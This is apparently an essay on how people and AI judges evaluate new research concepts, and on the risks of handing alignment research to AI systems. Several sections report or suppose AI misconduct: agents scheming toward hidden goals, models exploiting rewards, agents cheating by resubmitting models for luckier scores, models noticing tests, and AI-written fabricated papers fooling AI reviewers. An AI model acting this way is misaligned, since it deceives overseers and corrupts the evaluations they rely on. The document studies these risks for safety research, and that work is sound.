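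Unfamiliar words raise laypeople's satisfaction with an explanation most when the explanation is bad. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, by Cruz and Lombrozo, reports nine experiments in which 6,698 participants judged explanations of varying quality. One circular explanation of why some candy sparks when crushed was only that crushing candy can result in visible light. Adding technical terms such as "charged leptons" to circular explanations like this raised satisfaction by 0.68 points, from 2.81, and made-up terms also raised it. Jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying, apparently because people assume that it fills a gap, and a complete explanation has few gaps.

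People can reasonably infer something from a name. If a doctor says a patient has a named condition, other doctors have probably seen it before and may know how to treat it. *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* (Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman, 2020) tested whether people still rely on this inference when it fails. In the study's stories, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has an unfounded fear of parasites, and one answers that the patient has "perreptophobia". Some participants read that mental health experts already used this name, and others read that the two colleagues had just made it up. Both versions said that nothing else was known about the condition.

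Participants thought the established name answered the question better, even for conditions whose symptoms occurred together by accident in the story. Mental health professionals gave all the uninformative names low ratings but still somewhat preferred the established ones (*p* = 0.039). When the researchers drew attention to the difference between the stories, the professionals' preference disappeared but laypeople's did not.

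These results suggest that a warning helps experts. They also show how a relabeled metric could gain credibility. Once a few papers have used "value stability", readers may find the term more explanatory, even if nobody has learned anything new about the metric.

### What acceptance by peer reviewers shows

In 2025, a paper written entirely by an automated researcher passed peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, The AI Scientist. With the organizers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned.

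The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of three papers has a 70% chance, at least one will get in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), and on average about two will, so getting one accepted is unremarkable. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the same point in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, saying a mediocre graduate student could do as well. The team had also picked the system's most promising work at each stage, and its own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

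The workshop's reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones, which made the test fairer in this respect than the shadow evaluations, whose graders knew what they were grading. However, the accepted paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that fail, so we can learn little from its acceptance about whether such a system can propose a good concept.

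At more selective conferences, acceptance depends heavily on who happens to review the paper. NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, tested this in 2021 by sending 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). If they had accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time (50.6%).

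*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes a similar experiment that the conference ran in 2014 with 170 papers. The result was almost the same, so the field's enormous growth between the two experiments doesn't seem to have made reviewing much worse.

The two committees still agreed more often than they would have by chance. Each committee accepted about 49% of the papers that the other accepted, but only 15% of those that the other did not. Many of the disagreements were also close calls. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if we count the committees as agreeing whenever one of them had marked its decision as borderline.

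The two committees agreed even less about which papers were the best. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. So a paper's selection for special attention is little reason to trust its concept more.

Reviewers also decide whether to publish a whole paper rather than judging only the concept it proposes, so a useful method can get a paper accepted even if its explanation is weak. For example, the batch normalization paper was published with a weak explanation based on internal covariate shift.

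AI reviewers make different mistakes. Yamada and colleagues built one that combines five reviews by a language model into a single decision, and compared it with the committees from the 2021 experiment:

| | Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | AI reviewer, ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a paper that the conference or other committee rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Rejects a paper that the conference or other committee accepted | 52% | 17% |
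| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a reviewer gets the accepted papers right and how often it gets the rejected ones right. The AI reviewer has the same score as the humans, but it accepts three times as many of the rejected papers, which is the worse kind of mistake for someone trying to keep out empty concepts. The comparison is rough, because 44% of the ICLR papers had been accepted, compared with 23% of the NeurIPS ones, and a lenient reviewer lets in fewer bad papers when more of the papers are good.

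An author can also try to exploit this leniency. *BadScientist* (2025) had a research agent write convincing papers about fabricated results, and found that these papers can fool AI reviewers.

### How often experts agree

Experts in a narrow field might judge research better than conference reviewers do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested this with ten AI safety researchers who had six months to four years of experience. The researchers scored 135 research proposals from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, from 1 to 5.

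Four researchers scored each proposal. They first worked alone and said how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To test whether a preference for one proposal over another was reliable, Baig and colleagues checked how often the two researchers in the other pair shared it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
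|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasize that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but the first figure covers all judgments before the discussion, while the second covers only the strongly confident ones after it. Agreement over all judgments fell from 53% to 49%, so discussion alone did not help. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose by nine points, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, that could easily be chance.

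The difference between confident and unconfident judgments after the discussion is much larger, at more than 20 points. The discussions may have helped mainly by showing researchers which of their opinions to trust. A judge who is unsure about a concept after talking to a colleague should probably not get a vote on it.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The other researchers preferred the same proposal 77% of the time. Experts can recognize a clear difference in quality fairly reliably, but most comparisons are not so clear. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion (18%) involved strong confidence.

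Some of the disagreement is avoidable. In the transcripts, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, 6% because the text confused both researchers, and 9% because one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. The researchers had about six minutes for each proposal before discussing it, so misreadings are not surprising.

Other disagreements would remain even if judges read more carefully. Researchers had different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave (23%), or gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality (21%). Asking judges narrower questions should therefore help. For example, two experts who disagree about whether value stability is a good concept should still agree on whether its definition already includes the outcome it is meant to predict.

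AI models did worse than the researchers on the 92 pairs. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. The newest models in the test came out in the summer of 2026, so later ones may do better.

Two of the models' weaknesses are easy to work around. Some changed their estimated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, at least on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

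Agreement doesn't show that the judgments were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. All ten researchers also came from two organizations in the same field, so they may share some blind spots. Low agreement figures are more informative than high ones, because when two experts disagree about a concept, either at least one of them is wrong or they are answering different questions.

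### AI judges and conceptual arguments

AI models seem to do better at judging single arguments. The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset is designed to measure this in subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, where people often can't check the final answer. It contains 560 texts that defend a position and 1,461 critiques of them (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). For instance, a text might claim that a certain rule for making decisions is irrational, and a critique might reply that one of the text's premises is false. The task is to judge how good the critique is, which experts can do without first settling whether the position is correct.

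Experts rated each critique on seven scales, including how central its target is to the position and whether the critique is correct. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Experts don't agree perfectly with each other, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85.

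The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA with two other tests. ACCoRD checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model should not think that two things are both true with a higher probability than it gives to one of them alone. DTBench asks multiple-choice questions about decision theory, such as what to do when someone can accurately predict your choice. An ideal model could score 100 on both of these, and LMCA makes up 60% of the index, so the estimated ceiling is

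0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

As of August 10, 2026, the highest score was 73.6, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Even with perfect scores on the other two tests, Opus 5 would have needed about 56 on LMCA to reach that total, since (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56. Its ratings must therefore have correlated with the experts' at 0.56 or higher. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

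Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a high LMCA score partly means agreeing with Cooper. As a check, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and they agreed with each other considerably more than models agreed with people. This makes the ratings more credible, though the whole group may share some assumptions. The other 40% of the index covers consistency and decision theory. Both are useful skills for a judge, but a model could have them and still overrate a metric because it has a good name.

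#### Worthless critiques with top marks

An experiment with the same dataset shows how an AI judge can overrate machine-written text. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first, and the researchers then trained it to give ratings close to the experts'.

On one set of critiques that the researchers had kept out of training, 100 had received an expert rating of 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Here is how often the judge gave these worthless critiques a rating of at least 0.9:

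| Worthless critiques | Number | Top marks before training | Top marks after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI models | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge's liking for the fluent, confident style of AI writing could explain the gap between 29% and 10%, but part of the gap may come from how the researchers built the dataset. They had used AI judges to filter the machine-written critiques, so the bad ones that remained were more likely to be ones that AI judges overrate. The researchers describe this selection as fairly weak, and nobody had chosen the critiques to fool Qwen in particular. Still, the gap is not a clean measurement of a preference for machine writing.

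The judge's ratings hardly changed when the critiques were rewritten, even before training, so it was not reacting to the exact words. Training also improved its ratings of the rewritten versions. The judge could still have been using something that survives a rewrite, such as a confident tone.

Training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge, across five ways of dividing the data. This is encouraging because the training used only a few hundred expert-rated critiques. The researchers want to use judges like this one to train models to argue better, but they expect that training to push the models toward the judge's weaknesses. The judge may then do less well, and could miss new worthless critiques even if it had caught every one in a fixed set.

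None of these studies tested whether a new name alone sways an AI judge. It might, since GPT-5.5 tended to prefer theories with more latent variables, as we saw earlier, and Cruz and Lombrozo suspect that language models have picked up people's taste for jargon. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a judge the same paper with and without the new name.

### A protocol for a review panel

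The following procedure is meant to limit the effect of names and measure what remains. The studies above support several of its parts, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure.

1. **Remove the name.** An editor who will not vote makes a second version of each paper with the definition in place of the new term.
2. **Start with the definition.** Judges read this version and write down, in their own words, what the author measured and how it explains the result.
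3. **Rate alone, then discuss.** Each judge answers a few narrow questions, gives an overall rating and states a confidence level. Judges then talk in pairs and revise their ratings privately.
4. **Leave the name in some papers.** For a random half of the papers, different for each judge, the judge gets the original version instead. The panel bases its decision about a concept on the judges who did not see its name.
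5. **Plant some concepts.** The editor mixes in concepts that are known to be empty and others that are known to be good, without telling the judges which they are.

| Part of the protocol | What studies have tested | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Definition before name | Names make explanations more satisfying, and drawing professionals' attention to an established name removed their preference for it | Reading the definition first protects judges from a name they see later |
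| Explaining in one's own words | This roughly halved the advantage that jargon gave circular explanations among laypeople | It also works for experts reading whole papers |
| Rating alone, then discussing | Strongly confident judgments after discussion matched other experts' more often | Those judgments are more often correct, and the discussion itself helps |
| Versions with and without the name | Giffin and colleagues used this design with short stories | The effect is large enough to matter when experts read papers |
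| Planted concepts | Critiques that experts had rated as worthless exposed an AI judge's errors | Planted concepts resemble the real ones closely enough |

Step 2 takes the most effort, but good evidence supports it. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5 after Cruz and Lombrozo's participants tried to write their own explanations. Trying to explain something seems to show people that they understood it less well than they thought. If a judge cannot explain a result without the word "conviction", the paper probably has a gap.

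If a name raises ratings by half a standard deviation, as in the first naming experiment, the comparison in step 4 needs about 55 ratings of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the effect is as small as in the Russian replication, it needs about 120 of each. Ten judges who each read 12 papers would provide 60 ratings of each version. That is enough to estimate how much names affect the panel's ratings overall, but far too few to measure the effect of any one name.

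The version without the name repeats a long definition, so it may also be harder to read, and judges could mark it down for that alone. The editor can check for this by giving some judges a third version that replaces the name with a code such as G0034. If the paper does equally well with the code and with "value stability", the suggestive name isn't helping it.

#### Planting concepts

To make an empty concept, the editor can have an AI system rename a familiar metric and write a paper around it. Random substitutes from a null model would also work. The good concepts must have already held up under interventions and on new data, and ideally they come from a neighboring field so that the judges don't recognize them. The same AI system should rewrite all the concepts, or the judges may learn to recognize the planted ones by their style.

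The planted concepts let the panel estimate how far to trust its own approvals. Let *s* be the share of good plants that the judges approve, *f* the share of empty plants they approve, and *p* the share of real submissions they approve. If the plants are typical, the share of submissions that are good is about

*g* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the judges approve 80% of the good plants, 30% of the empty ones and 45% of the submissions. Then *g* is (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30), or 30%. Good submissions that the judges approve make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of all submissions, so only 0.24 / 0.45 = 53% of the approved submissions are good. If the judges approved just 10% of empty concepts, 77% of the submissions they approved would be good.

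Testing judges with planted empty concepts takes more than a handful. If the judges see five and reject them all, they could still be approving as many as 45% of such concepts. With 30 rejections out of 30, the upper limit falls to about 10%. A panel that meets only once can't review that many, but a journal or a research lab could collect enough over a year.

An AI judge can take the same test much faster, reading hundreds of planted papers in an afternoon. When it compares two papers, it should see them in both orders. Until its error rates on the planted papers are close to the human judges', it seems best to let it raise objections but not vote. Its objections can be valuable even if its ratings are not. In the shadow evaluations, an AI reviewer pointed out the hand-picked personality traits before any human grader did.

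The human judges should know the specific subject well, as Baig and colleagues recommend for future studies of expert judgment. Specialists are more likely to recognize a renamed metric, but also more likely to have a rival concept to defend. The panel can reduce this bias by including specialists from competing schools and asking each of them, before the discussion, what result would change their mind.

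## Delegating alignment theory to AI systems

A review panel may need to be tested with planted concepts for a year before it knows how far to trust its own approvals. Researchers who want AI systems to take over the study of alignment may have to decide how far to trust such approvals sooner than that. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and showing that they do.

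*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of the plan before criticizing it. Researchers first check that their current AI agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Those agents then do much of the research on whether the next generation is scheming. If the evidence is good enough, the developer deploys the next generation, which helps assess the one after that. Humans hand over more of the work each time, until the agents are assessing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

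In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic argues optimistically that people do not have to align superintelligence themselves. They only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. If people could eventually have solved the remaining problems, the model can too.

Concepts matter more in alignment than in most research because nobody can safely observe the outcome of interest. A biologist can test whether a drug cures mice by giving it to some, but alignment researchers cannot give a powerful AI system a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and see whether it takes it. They have to study proxies instead, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what the proxy implies about how the powerful system would behave, and a name like "value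 stability" can lead people to assume an answer before anyone has argued for it. Researchers in most fields eventually get results that contradict a misleading name, but in alignment the first such result could be the catastrophe itself.

### Three kinds of research

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Flattery by language models illustrates the differences:

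| Kind of research | Example | How people evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Reducing a model's score on a flattery test | They check the score |
| Normal science | Finding out why a training method reduces flattery | They run experiments, test predictions and sometimes check mathematics |
| Conceptual research | Deciding whether a low flattery score is a reason to give a model more power | They think and argue about it |

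Carlsmith believes that people have a good record of evaluating normal science, because experiments and formal methods eventually settle many disputes. Their record is much weaker in philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where people argue and reach a view but never find out whether they were right.

Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how it can be checked, not on the kind of thinking it involves. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. Research can also change category. Carlsmith notes that some early proposals for supervising advanced AI were conceptual when they appeared, but researchers can now test them on real models. Mathematics cannot always replace conceptual research. A proof can show that a system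 satisfies a formal definition of honesty, but not that the definition captures what people mean by honesty.

Carlsmith's main reason for optimism is that AI systems could automate the testable research first and use it to make the rest easier. They could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of helping people judge difficult work, on reading a model's internal processes, and on how behavior in one setting carries over to another. If researchers found that a kind of AI judge was reliable on questions with known answers, and understood why, they would have some reason to trust it on questions without known answers. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in subjects like philosophy, where people disagree about what good work looks like.

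Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI researcher as good as the top human experts without major untestable conceptual advances. Some conceptual work would remain even then, because someone has to combine the experimental results into an overall estimate of the risk.

The testable part of alignment work may be smaller than it looks. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups the design of metrics and benchmarks with conceptual work, even though experimenters usually do it and often find it the hardest part of their job. An AI system can find out what raises a chosen metric, but no comparable signal shows whether the metric was a good choice. Cotton-Barratt warns that developers could become better at aligning models than at measuring how aligned they are. Training a model to do well on the best available metrics might then make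 it less aligned than following the developers' best guess would.

A mistaken explanation can also spread even when it is testable. The internal covariate shift explanation, for example, was widely adopted before researchers found that it failed.

### Checking one flaw or checking for all of them

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied to Carlsmith that normal science already depends heavily on conceptual work. Wentworth had looked up how long neurons take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the molecules they use to signal each other, and found estimates of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. The shorter estimate seemed to come from measuring how quickly the molecules left the gap between two neurons and assuming that reabsorption had removed them. Wentworth thinks most of them had drifted out of the gap.

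A researcher who relied only on experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is messy. The measurements are fine, but one is mislabeled. Someone has to suspect the mislabeling before anyone can test for it, and Wentworth expects some alignment experiments to have mislabeled measurements too.

Carlsmith answered that this takes conceptual thinking but is not conceptual research, because biologists can test the suspicion once someone raises it. For example, they could block reabsorption and see whether the molecules still leave the gap as quickly. If an AI system proposed the correction, people could test it the same way instead of having to trust the system.

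Wentworth then pointed out that a judge can usually check whether a flaw an AI system reports in a paper is real, but has nothing to check if the system reports that the paper has no important flaws. Wentworth had already seen language models praise a theory without mentioning that it was badly confused. He doubted that more training would reliably fix this, because models tend to learn to exploit whatever reward they get.

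Carlsmith replied that other fields face the same problem. A company that asks an AI system for a better language model design can test the suggestions, but cannot tell whether the system missed a better one. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to make AI systems thorough, and alignment researchers should benefit, at least if the systems are not deliberately withholding ideas. Wentworth largely agreed with the comparison, but thought it did not show which methods would make AI systems good at this kind of work.

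Carlsmith's answer gives good reason to expect AI systems to become more thorough, but it is less convincing about the consequences when they aren't thorough. A developer that misses a flaw in a safety metric may deploy a dangerous model, which is more serious than the slightly worse product a company ends up with when it misses a better design.

A judge can still plant known flaws to estimate how many flaws an AI reviewer misses, much as a panel can plant empty concepts. If the reviewer finds 45 of 50 planted flaws, it probably misses between 3% and 22% of flaws of that kind. The estimate does not cover kinds of flaw that nobody has thought to plant.

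### How errors could survive review

In a paper written at the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and their coauthors argue that delegating alignment theory to AI systems could fail even if none of the systems is scheming. Everyone involved could do honest work that passes careful review and still conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues begin by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task does not, although people can still make some fuzzy judgments well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains many of these, including deciding what a proxy shows about the real property and combining many uncertain results into one estimate of risk.

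If people train AI systems on flawed judgments, the systems will learn the flaws. Training will also remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Suppose an AI system's papers contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. After training, the papers contain 10 obvious errors and the same 20 subtle ones. Reviewers now find 11 and miss 19. The papers are better, but the number of errors reviewers find has fallen by 85%, while the number they miss has fallen by only 27%.

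AI systems can also make mistakes that a reviewer might not check for, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the file name, the name reveals what the test is for.

At first, people choose the metrics and AI systems try to improve results on them. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to invent the metrics as well later on, and any flaw in a metric will then spread to all the research that uses it. They also expect safety assessments to drift toward concepts and structures unfamiliar to people. It then gets harder to restate a claim without its new term, because the term's definition may contain several other new terms, each with its own definition. As in mathematics, replacing a few layers of terms with their definitions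 can produce a text far too long for anyone to read.

Other sciences have recovered from bad concepts by continuing to test them. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light traveled. Physicists gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. They had decades to correct the mistake because it did no great harm in the meantime. A developer that wrongly believes a powerful model is safe may not get the chance to correct that belief.

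This argument is about what could happen, and it comes with little direct evidence that AI systems' errors are already harder to catch than people's. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, as they were in the persona study. The argument also partly applies to human researchers, who have always had reasons to write papers that please reviewers. It becomes more worrying as AI systems get better at satisfying reviewers and write more papers than people have time to read.

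### Ten studies that share a metric

Even if each study states its uncertainty correctly, someone can combine them incorrectly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

A shared metric has the same effect. Suppose all ten studies use value stability, and there is a 0.2 chance that the metric is misconceived, which would make every study wrong. Each study also has a 0.1 chance of going wrong independently, perhaps because of a coding error. The chance that any particular study is wrong is

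1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

Someone who assumed that the studies were independent would calculate the chance that all ten are wrong as 0.28¹⁰, or about 0.000003. The correct figure is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.2

This makes an enormous difference to a safety assessment. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming. A study that has gone wrong would clear a scheming model, while a sound study would catch it, and every study clears a model that is not scheming. All ten studies clear the model. On the assumption of independence, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in three million. With the shared metric, it falls only to

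(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

A single study would have brought it down to 3.0%, so the other nine studies contribute very little. Ninety more would contribute almost nothing.

A second metric would help much more. If five of the studies used a different metric, with an independent 0.2 chance of being misconceived, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about 0.04, and the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.4%. But the metrics must differ in substance. If the same AI system proposed both, and there is a 0.1 chance that a single misunderstanding invalidates both, the chance of scheming cannot fall below about 1.1%, however many studies there are.

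In practice, the first number, 0.2, is an uncertain judgment about a concept, and the arithmetic only shows how much depends on it. Connections between studies can also be hard to see, or can change suddenly. For instance, many studies might assume that a model cannot influence its own training. If a later model learns to do so, all of those studies could fail at once.

### Ten failures that researchers can measure

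The best evidence for the plan so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The study covered ten problems that already had benchmarks, including deception, flattery, power seeking and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small language model, and shared their results. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

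The agents' score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen, Wen and Kirchner combined the results of three to five benchmarks for each problem with a geometric mean, which makes it hard for a good result to make up for a bad one. An agent that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%.

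The agents reduced all ten failures. For every failure, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and another grades the conversation.

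The team also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

The study has several good safeguards against after-the-fact explanation. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before seeing the results, and could not edit it afterwards. Another AI system checked the paper against the code. According to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the team flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, mostly for resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of these became a reported method.

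The improvements may have made the models worse in other ways. The best methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The study's check on general abilities could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it could not rule out a moderate loss.

#### What the agents did not have to judge

People had already chosen the ten failures, defined them and selected the benchmarks. The agents had to improve the scores, the kind of task Carlsmith calls "number go up". The study therefore shows that automated researchers can do useful alignment work once they have a metric, but it does not test whether they can propose a good one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

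One side experiment shows why the choice of metric matters. When the agents tried to raise their score on just one benchmark, the result did not generalize. They could evidently raise that score without changing the trait it was supposed to measure. Using several benchmarks helped, but people decided which benchmarks measured the same trait.

Some of the held-out tests provide stronger evidence about the concepts than others. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in its data, the held-out test used an agent with tools, which is a substantial change. For power seeking, the test used new text-adventure games from a collection the agents had already worked with. Success there shows that the method works on new games, but a model could choose kinder options in games and still seek power elsewhere. The held-out test for reward hacking used the same collection, so part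 of the evidence for two supposedly different traits comes from similar choices in similar games. A test of discriminant validity would check whether training for one trait improves the other just as much.

The Petri audits are better evidence because they measure the same traits by another method, though they still depend on people's descriptions of each trait and on an AI judge. As with batch normalization, a good result doesn't show that a method works for the reason given in the paper. The check on each agent's paper established only that the paper described the code accurately.

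A smaller experiment came closer to the plan of having each generation help with the next. The team had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on that same audit, and people had chosen what it covered. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), its announcement of the study, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and presents the benchmarks as measures of common failures. A model could avoid all ten of these failures and still have others that nobody has identified.

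### Testing "value stability" before deployment

Suppose an automated researcher offers a high value stability score as evidence that a model is safe. Researchers can run most of the tests today:

| Test | Can researchers run it today? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the claims without the name | Yes, with the paper and the code | Whether the restated claims are true |
| Compare it with random substitutes | Yes, using questions about other subjects | Whether the moral questions are the right ones |
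| Compare it with existing measures | Yes, though independent models are scarce | Whether someone left out a better measure |
| Raise it and see what changes | Yes, on open models or inside a company | Whether the effect is the same in much more capable models |
| Try it on new models and tasks | Yes, with simulated pressure from users | Whether models behave the same way when the stakes are real |
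| Show it to judges without its name | Yes | Whether the judges share a blind spot |
| Give a powerful model a real chance to cause serious harm | Not safely | |

If value stability passed the first six tests, researchers would have learned that training a model to answer reworded moral questions consistently makes it less likely to abandon a task under pressure. That would be useful, but a developer deciding whether to deploy a more powerful model wants to know whether that model will keep to its intended values when it could gain a lot by dropping them.

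Researchers can get closer to an answer without taking the dangerous step. They can secretly train small models to pursue a bad goal and see whether the score distinguishes them from ordinary models. They can also give models fake opportunities to do harm in a sealed-off computer system. If the score predicts behavior equally well in models of five sizes, that is some reason to expect it to work in the next size up, but a weak one if the next model is the first that can recognize the fake opportunities. Leike reports early signs that models notice when someone is testing them, but guesses that this explains little of the recent improvement in Anthropic's models.

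The tests also do not show whether a developer should want a high score. A model with terrible values could answer every reworded question consistently and pursue a terrible goal very persistently. Even a model with nearly correct values might be safer if people could still change those values. Whether stability is good depends on what is stable and on who may need to correct it, even though the word suggests something good.

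### Options for the remaining judgment

Someone still has to decide whether the concept is the right one and how much evidence the proxy results provide about a powerful model. The main options are to have people make that judgment, to train AI systems on easier cases and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, or to break the judgment into parts that people can check. A developer could combine these options.

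#### Keep it with people

AI systems could propose definitions and run experiments while people decide which definitions to rely on. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, thinks AI can help brainstorm formal definitions but cannot yet judge whether one captures the right concern. He therefore recommends investing in researchers with good judgment rather than in more people to run experiments.

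If people had to approve every new concept, they could easily become the bottleneck. Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research because AI systems could soon speed up the development of more powerful AI, while human experts remain scarce. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

People are also not very good at these judgments. In the TASTE study of research proposals, AI safety researchers usually lacked strong confidence in their preferences, even after discussing them. More experienced researchers disagree about fundamental questions. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of a debate held that August, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime pessimist about AI, opens by saying that current institutions probably can't align superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's coauthors, signaled strong disagreement. At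 least one of them is badly wrong, and a developer that leaves the decision to people must still choose which people to rely on.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest improvements, such as selecting and training judges carefully and having AI systems point out the most important decisions in their work. They doubt that these will be enough. People can at least limit the damage by reviewing the few metrics that many studies share before they review individual studies, since a mistake in a shared metric does the most harm.

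#### Train on easier cases

Another option is to train an AI system on judgments that people can check, then rely on it for judgments they can't. For example, researchers might train it to predict the results of alignment experiments and hope that it also learns which experiments reveal something important. Leike suggests collecting examples of good research judgment, or writing a detailed scoring guide and revising it until AI systems can no longer exploit it.

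Bowkis and colleagues object that the training can be no better than the evaluations behind it. If an honesty test measures something other than honesty, an AI system that learns to predict the test's results will learn about that other thing. If people cannot evaluate the hard judgments, they cannot check directly whether the skill has carried over. Leike says that Anthropic has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025, and does not really know why.

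Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI systems on completed projects that are too recent to be in their training data. A similar test could partly check how well AI systems judge concepts. Researchers could show the original batch normalization paper to a model trained only on text from before 2018, and ask whether internal covariate shift would hold up and what experiment would test it. With a few dozen such cases, including some concepts that succeeded, they could measure how often the model was right. But the test would include only concepts that people eventually managed to settle, and the worrying ones may be different.

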